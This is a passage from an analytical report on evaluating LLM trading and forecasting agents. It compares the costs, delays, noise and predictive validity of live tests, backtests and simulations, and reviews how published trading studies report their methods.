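| 4.8% | 0% | No approvals |
| 9.6% | 8% | 10.2 years |
| 14.4% | 70% | 9.2 years |
| 19.2% | 99% | 6.9 years |
| 28.8% | 100% | 4.2 years |

Checking every day makes an edge harder to detect, but the study's comparison leaves out much of this effect. A version that checked only on the last day found the 14.4% edge in 67% of cases, slightly less often than the version that checked every day. But the last-day version also had to reach 480, which takes a result at least 3.5 standard errors above zero. An ordinary one-time test corrected for 24 strategies needs only 2.9.

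A similar calculation applies to a live contest. With the best bet size, the logarithm of the gambler's wealth grows by about half the squared Sharpe ratio each year. An agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 takes about six years on average to reach the threshold of 20. If it is one of six entrants, the threshold rises to 120 and the average wait to almost ten years. Anytime-valid tests can also compare forecasts, because the difference between two Brier scores lies between −1 and 1. Benhamou and colleagues cite a method for this that Henzi and Ziegel published in 2022.

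Approval means that a strategy probably had an edge at some point during the test, not that it still has one. If the edge disappears, the gambler's wealth still includes the earlier winnings. Promote therefore requires a new test, which draws on the same budget, before it renews an approval.

### What a live test costs

Model calls cost about as much per forecast in a live test as in a replay. Chai and colleagues' forecasting system made an average of 47 tool calls per question, so 400 questions would take about 19,000 calls. Running a simpler agent five times and taking the majority answer used 81 calls per question.

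Frequent live trading uses far more model calls than a typical backtest. Alpha Arena prompted each model every two to three minutes, so each received at least 8,000 prompts in 17 days. Wang's agents made one decision every five trading days, so all 91 backtest runs together took 4,394 decisions.

Live forecasting also needs a steady supply of new questions and a way to settle them. ForecastBench automates much of this work. Epoch AI describes a system that collects new questions and outcomes every night. Comparisons with human forecasters are harder to automate. For one comparison in an early tournament, Metaculus paid ten Pro forecasters to answer 100 questions each, or 1,000 forecasts in total. Metaculus also offers $175,000 a year in prizes. The $50,000 in prizes for a main tournament comes to about $170 for each of the 297 questions it scored in spring, not counting any payments to Pros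 or staff.

Trading tests also put money at risk. The six accounts in Alpha Arena's first season lost about $17,000 in total. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite another test, Prediction Arena, in which six models traded on prediction markets with real money for 57 days. Each lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, while the average loss on Polymarket was 1.1%.

| Test | Main costs | Time until a result |
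|---|---|---|
| Wang's backtest, 91 runs | 4,394 model decisions | No wait for outcomes |
| ForecastBench | Model calls, automated questions | 50 days |
| Metaculus, spring 2026 | $50,000 in prizes, ten paid Pros | About five months |
| Alpha Arena, first season | $60,000 at risk, at least 8,000 prompts per model | 17 days, too short to show skill |

### New models arrive before the results

For a developer, the largest burden of a live test is often the wait for results. OpenAI's GPT-5 first took part in ForecastBench on 31 August 2025 and was due to appear on the leaderboard 50 days later, on 20 October, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). In the 12 and a half months to mid-September 2026, OpenAI released at least five newer models (GPT-5.2, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6 and GPT-6), or about one every two and a half months.

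ForecastBench's 50-day wait takes up about two-thirds of the two and a half months between releases. A Metaculus tournament whose last questions resolve after five months spans two releases, and a four-year trading record would span about 19. Over two and a half months, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is about 2.2, so only a measured ratio above 4.4 would be clearly distinguishable from zero before the agent's successor was released.

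A live forecasting test can come close to collecting 400 independent questions in two and a half months. That would take just over five questions a day, while Metaculus scored 297 questions that opened over 98 days, or about three a day. The questions would also have to resolve quickly, which rules out long-term forecasts.

A developer can keep a trading account open and switch it to each new model. After four years the record may be long enough to show skill, but it will combine the results of several models, not just the one then in use. Running an old model alongside the new one allows a direct comparison, but only from the day the new one starts trading.

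Backtests limited to dates after a model's knowledge cutoff require no waiting, but their records are as short as those of live tests. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) adds that models with different cutoffs don't share the same test window. In Wang's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a cutoff in July 2025 and Claude Haiku 5.5 in June 2026. The market data ended on 11 November 2026, so less than five months of it was new to both models. That is too little to tell which performed better unless their Sharpe ratios differed enormously.

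## What a live score measures

Developers accept these waits because a live score seems to mean more than a score on old tasks. The argument for live tests has three steps:

1. Nobody knows the outcomes when the agent acts, so it can't have memorised them.
2. The agent faces real conditions, which resemble those it will meet in use.
3. A high live score therefore reflects ability that people can use.

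Yu, Li and You (2025) argue in *LiveTradeBench* that ordinary benchmarks use fixed problems without real uncertainty, and that live evaluation is the most faithful test of trading ability.

The first step is sound but narrow. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) accept it in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, but point out that a live record still has to show how the developer selected the agent, what its trades cost and how uncertain the result is. The other two steps are weaker because a live test can be artificial in many ways and its score depends on more than the agent's ability.

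### What goes into a trading profit

An agent that holds shares in a rising market can make money without skill. In Wang's 91 backtest runs, market and investment-style exposure accounted for a median of 78% of the return. No run had a statistically significant alpha, and the agents' decisions did no better than random picks from the same sector. A live account's return also combines the effects of market and style exposure with any skill the agent has.

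A skilled agent can also fail to make money. If it reads an earnings report correctly but faster traders have already acted on it, there may be no profit left to make. Zhu and Cai describe a chain from ability to profit: the agent needs information in time, a useful signal, positions it can afford, orders that other traders fill, and a return that exceeds its costs. An agent can lose at one stage everything it gained at the stage before. They cite research by Lopez-Lira and Tang in which a language model's reading of headlines predicted share prices less well as ChatGPT spread. This was probably because more traders were using similar tools, not because the model had become worse at reading.

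An agent can keep making money after it has stopped working as intended. In *FORESIGHT-9*, Luo, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran trading agents through nine invented futures running to the end of 2035. The agents were supposed to keep discovering new trading signals. In one run, the agent's library of signals shrank to nothing and its holdings drifted towards equal amounts of every asset, but it still gained 86%.

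A rule that split the money equally among the 15 assets and rebalanced every ten trading days beat 31 of the 36 agent runs. The invented prices may have favoured this rule, since it gained 70% on average, while buying the same assets and never rebalancing gained 22%. Even so, an agent's profit is hard to interpret without knowing what a simple rule would have earned.

### What goes into a forecasting score

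Competition matters less in forecasting, because a correct forecast earns the same Brier score however many other people made it. But the score depends heavily on what the agent can look up, as the copied market prices on ForecastBench showed. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) found that every model with access to market prices converged on the crowd's forecast without reliably beating it, including both an untrained model with 35 billion parameters and Claude Opus 4.5. The study therefore hides prices from its agents.

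Wang and colleagues found in their replay that search tools also raise scores. *ForecastGym* (2026) tries to separate the effect of the model from that of its sources by giving four models from different developers controlled evidence and by comparing search providers.

This matters a lot to a buyer who wants to draw conclusions about the model alone, but not to one who will use the same model with the same tools on similar questions. Even a single event can test several abilities. The World Cup agents had almost the same accuracy but differed widely in how they bet and how they judged their own mistakes.

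### LiveTradeBench: 21 models over 50 days

LiveTradeBench gave 21 language models the same software and had them manage two simulated portfolios for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. One portfolio could hold 15 large US stocks and cash. The other could hold bets for or against ten events on Polymarket, such as a US recession in 2025.

At each step, the agent saw its holdings, current and past prices, and recent news, then decided what percentage of its money to put in each asset. The software adjusted the portfolio at market prices. The data were live, but other conditions were unrealistic because the agents paid no fees or spreads, saw only titles and summaries of news articles, and couldn't bet on a stock falling.

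The table shows nine of the models and the median of all 21.

| Model | Return, stocks | Sharpe ratio, stocks | Return, Polymarket | Sharpe ratio, Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +6.3% | 2.64 | −33.7% | −1.74 |
| o3 | +6.0% | 2.57 | −54.8% | −3.68 |
| GPT-5 | +5.3% | 2.19 | −24.0% | −0.49 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +5.2% | 2.18 | +1.6% | 0.43 |
| Grok 4 | +4.3% | 1.75 | +7.4% | 1.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | +3.6% | 1.45 | +20.5% | 2.38 |
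| Llama 3.3 70B | +2.7% | 0.88 | +1.6% | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.0% | 0.61 | −35.2% | −1.65 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | +1.8% | 0.60 | −57.6% | −1.81 |
| Median of all 21 | +3.6% | 1.39 | −22.4% | −1.18 |

All 21 models made money on stocks, but only four did on Polymarket. The models' Sharpe ratios in the two markets were almost uncorrelated. The rank correlation between the models' returns and their Chatbot Arena scores was 0.054 for stocks and −0.38 for Polymarket. Yu and colleagues conclude that strong general ability does not imply strong trading performance, and that there is a gap between static tests and real-world competence.

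The data support the first half of this conclusion taken literally, because some highly rated models did trade badly. But they don't show that general ability is unrelated to trading ability. With 21 models, a correlation of 0.054 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.5, and a correlation of −0.38 has one from about −0.7 to 0.1, so the results are compatible with a moderate positive link on stocks.

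The returns are also very noisy. The models' stock returns differed from each other by an average of 1.5 percentage points. Wang's repeated year-long runs differed by an average of 5.2 points, which corresponds to roughly 2.3 points over 50 days if such gaps grow with the square root of time. The two studies used different software, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that luck alone could account for the differences between models. Noise also hides real relationships. If it accounted for 90% of the variation in returns, even a perfect link between general ability and trading ability would produce a correlation of only about 0.3.

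The results table also has no account that just held the 15 stocks, so it doesn't show whether any agent did better than that. To check whether the agents were guessing at random, Yu and colleagues replaced each day's portfolio with an earlier one and recalculated the returns. Delays lowered returns by about 2% on Polymarket, but a two-day delay raised stock returns by 0.03%. This is weak evidence of skill, particularly for stocks. Under the published formula, longer delays also shorten the measurement period, which changes the return by itself.

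One of their own examples shows that an agent can profit without predicting the event correctly. In October, most of the agents bet that Russia and Ukraine would reach a ceasefire in 2025. The agents made money when the price rose after President Zelenskyy visited the White House. The profit came from other traders changing their minds, whether or not a ceasefire followed.

### Forecasting scores do track general ability

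In forecasting, live and static scores agree much more closely. *Forecasting AI Forecasting* reports that the original ForecastBench study found accuracy improved in line with Chatbot Arena scores, which LiveTradeBench also used. The June version of *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) compared ForecastBench with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and found a rank correlation of 0.68 across 23 models.

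Sampling error alone would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between 0.68 and LiveTradeBench's 0.054. But part of the gap probably comes from measurement, since luck affects the results of 50 days of trading much more than it affects an average of hundreds of forecasts. Competition could explain the rest. Longer trading records for the same models would help tell these explanations apart, because if noise is the main cause, the correlation should rise as the records get longer.

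The link is stronger on some kinds of question than on others. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), 24 models forecast events in simulations of a city, a strategy game and an epidemic. Their overall scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the Epoch index. On strategy-game questions with a true probability between 5% and 95%, the correlation was only 0.18, and no model beat a base rate taken from other games. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) argues, based on 29 models, that more capable models make worse forecasts in some of the cases that matter most. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that success in a live tournament of business ventures was more closely related to scores on Humanity's Last Exam than to scores on general knowledge or coding, though it describes this analysis as exploratory.

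If a general score already predicts forecasting accuracy, a special forecasting test is worth running only when it adds information. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes criterion validity, meaning that a test's scores relate to some outcome outside the test, from incremental validity, meaning that they add information beyond general ability. Incremental validity is harder to show because most benchmarks overlap. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a study of 591 models in which scores on twelve tests had an average correlation of 0.73.

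Scores in the simulated worlds correlate strongly with scores on Metaculus's FutureEval (0.90) and Prophet Arena (0.86). When Lee and colleagues controlled for the Epoch index, both correlations remained positive, but their confidence intervals included zero. *CivWorldBench* (2026), another test based on a strategy game, compared its own score with a general index from Artificial Analysis. The general index better predicted both ForecastBench and FutureEval scores, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. Its correlation with Prophet Arena was −0.65. Each of these comparisons covers only three to five models, so no single correlation is strong evidence.

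### Judging a leaderboard by what it predicts

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, propose making prediction the standard for all agent leaderboards. They define predictive validity as the correlation between agents' ranks on the published tasks and their ranks on other tasks. Their example is a benchmark of agents that maintain industrial equipment, and they propose three tests of increasing difficulty:

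- **Held-out tasks.** The tester splits the tasks at random and checks whether the ranking on one part predicts the ranking on the other.
- **Another type of equipment.** The tester ranks agents on five of the benchmark's six categories and checks the ranking on the sixth.
- **Reworded tasks.** The tester rephrases requests, renames machines, shifts dates or adds irrelevant details, none of which should matter to an agent that understands the task.

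They also suggest a score for each agent *c*:

PV(*c*) = α × average score − β × instability of rank − γ × spread of scores across tasks

The instability is the standard deviation of the agent's rank across the three tests, and the spread is the interquartile range. Patel and colleagues leave the weights α, β and γ to be fitted on held-out tasks. A drawback of the formula is that it penalises an agent whose rank improves on harder tests as much as one whose rank falls.

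The main evidence comes from a 149-team contest with a public leaderboard and a hidden final evaluation. In the planning track, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.69 across 20 teams, but scores were 11.3 points lower on average in the hidden evaluation. In the execution track, the correlation was −0.13 across 13 teams, with a confidence interval from −0.64 to 0.45. Agents can also lose a lot of accuracy when tasks change. In a related benchmark, the pass rate fell from 84% on bearings to 43% on motors, and from 81% to 49% when users phrased their requests vaguely.

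Patel and colleagues commit in advance to conditions that would refute their position, which is unusual and welcome. For example, they would accept that rankings transfer well if the correlation reached 0.85 on at least two of the three tests. But noise can push a correlation below 0.85. If luck makes up 20% of the variation in scores on each set of tasks, two sets will have a correlation of only about 0.8 even if ability transfers perfectly. They would also count it in their favour if the top ten under the new score and the top ten under the average score overlapped by less than 0.85. The overlap is the number of shared entries divided by the number of distinct entries across both lists, so replacing a single entry lowers it to 9/11, or 0.82.

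They say they haven't run the full experiment and have no data linking any ranking to results in real factories. All three tests also use tasks with known answers. A live test would fit the idea of prediction better because its tasks come from a later time.

FORESIGHT-9 tests something close to this for trading. Luo and colleagues froze four trading agents, ranked them on market history from 2020 to 2026, and compared this ranking with the rankings in the nine invented futures. The median correlation was −0.8, and the agent that ranked first on the historical data came first in only one future. But four agents can be ranked in only 24 ways, and a random ranking would have a correlation of −0.8 or lower one time in six. The nine comparisons also aren't independent, because they all involve the same four agents. And the agents had learned from the same history on which they were ranked, so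 the result is little evidence about backtests on fresh data.

### Results that nobody can repeat

Researchers can check a benchmark result by running the benchmark again. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) argues that live trading tests have a reproducibility crisis, because each result comes from a period that can't be repeated. Language models add to the problem by making different trades in repeated runs, even with settings meant to remove randomness.

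Developers also update or withdraw models, so a leaderboard can rank models that were never tested under the same conditions. *CivWorldBench* notes that retired models on Prophet Arena keep their last scores. In the three-stage crypto study, the methods that did best in 2025 mostly lost money the following summer, so the test period can affect results more than the choice of method.

A baseline that runs at the same time makes scores from different periods easier to compare. Suppose one agent gains 10% while the market gains 12%, and in another period a second agent gains 3% while the market loses 5%. The first agent trailed the market by 2 percentage points, and the second beat it by 8. Comparing these differences is only fair if both agents took about as much risk as the market.

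Other researchers can also check a live result without repeating the test. According to Zhu and Cai, an independent replication should recalculate the score from the original log of decisions. Rerunning the code on newly downloaded data is less reliable because the data may have been revised.

Simulated worlds remove the problem more thoroughly. Lee and colleagues run a simulation up to a certain point, describe its state to the model and ask what will happen next. They then continue the simulation 1,000 times with different random numbers. If an event happens in 300 of these runs, its true probability is about 0.3, and a forecast of 0.4 gets an error of (0.4 − 0.3)² = 0.01. In the real world, the same forecast would score 0.36 if the event happened and 0.16 if it didn't, so the simulation removes most of the luck. New worlds can't leak through training data, and the score is available immediately.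 But simulations are less realistic, and skill at forecasting a computer game may not carry over to elections or supply chains.

*ForecastGym* combines a live test with a replay in another way. Like FutureSearch's backtests, it saves evidence while a question is still open, so researchers can replay it later along with the market price at the time.

### From frozen tests to real money

Offline and live tests can also follow one another, so that a developer finds cheap mistakes before risking money. Zhu and Cai recommend six stages for trading agents, each of which answers a different question:

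| Stage | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Offline test of a frozen agent | Can it do the task at all? |
| Replay of historical events | Does it cope when information arrives in order? |
| Shadow decisions, recorded live without placing orders | Does it still do well when nobody knows the outcome? |
| Paper orders through a broker | Do its decisions turn into valid orders? |
| A small amount of real money | What prices and costs does it actually get? |
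| More money and authority | Do the results hold up at a larger scale? |

Researchers can stop at any stage as long as they don't claim more than that stage shows. In particular, they shouldn't describe simulated trades as live trading.

From the shadow stage onwards, the evidence depends on a record that nobody can quietly change. Zhu and Cai propose a public log to which the developer can only add entries. Before each outcome is known, it should contain:

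- the versions of the model and data;
- the assets the agent was allowed to choose from;
- a hash of the prompt and trading rules, which is a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits them;
- the holdings the agent wants and the time of each order;
- the rules for correcting errors later.

The hash lets a developer keep the prompt secret and still prove later that it hasn't changed. The log should also keep rejected orders and missed decisions, since a developer could otherwise delete a bad day and call it a technical failure. An updated model starts a new record.

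Even a complete log may have been selected as the best of many, so Xu and colleagues recommend also logging unsuccessful candidates, failed runs and decisions to stop. The log has to begin when the search does, because nobody can reconstruct unrecorded experiments.

### What trading studies actually report

Published studies of trading agents fall well short of this. Xu and colleagues checked each of 18 papers from 2022 to 2026 for six common problems. For each check, the table leaves out papers to which it didn't apply.

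| Information needed | Papers | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When information arrived and trades took place | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Whether the model could remember the test period | 16 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| How the researchers chose the assets | 14 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| Trading costs | 14 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| How they chose the configuration, and how much repeated runs varied | 16 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
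| Separate results for at least two market periods | 14 | 4 | 8 | 2 |

(The review's own table gives six full and six partial reports in the last row, but its text explains why two of those six only partly qualify.)

Future information can enter a backtest before the agent makes its first trade. FinCon considered only stocks with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods, so a stock's inclusion depended partly on later news coverage. CryptoTrade justified its choice of prominent coins with market values from June 2024, although its main test periods were in 2023. FinMem chose its agent's attitude to risk by picking the setting that earned the highest return during the test. It also ran five repeated trials and a significance test, but these don't correct for that choice.

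No paper in the review corrected for the number of configurations tried, for example by using the deflated Sharpe ratio. Of ten eligible papers that used real market prices, eight had no continuous test lasting at least a year. Costs can also make a large difference. Xu and colleagues cite a one-year reproduction of TradingAgents on five stocks, in which the Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after them.

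The labels describe what a paper reports, and neither a missing detail nor full documentation shows whether its results are right. Xu and colleagues picked the 18 papers to cover different designs, so the counts don't show how common each gap is in the field.
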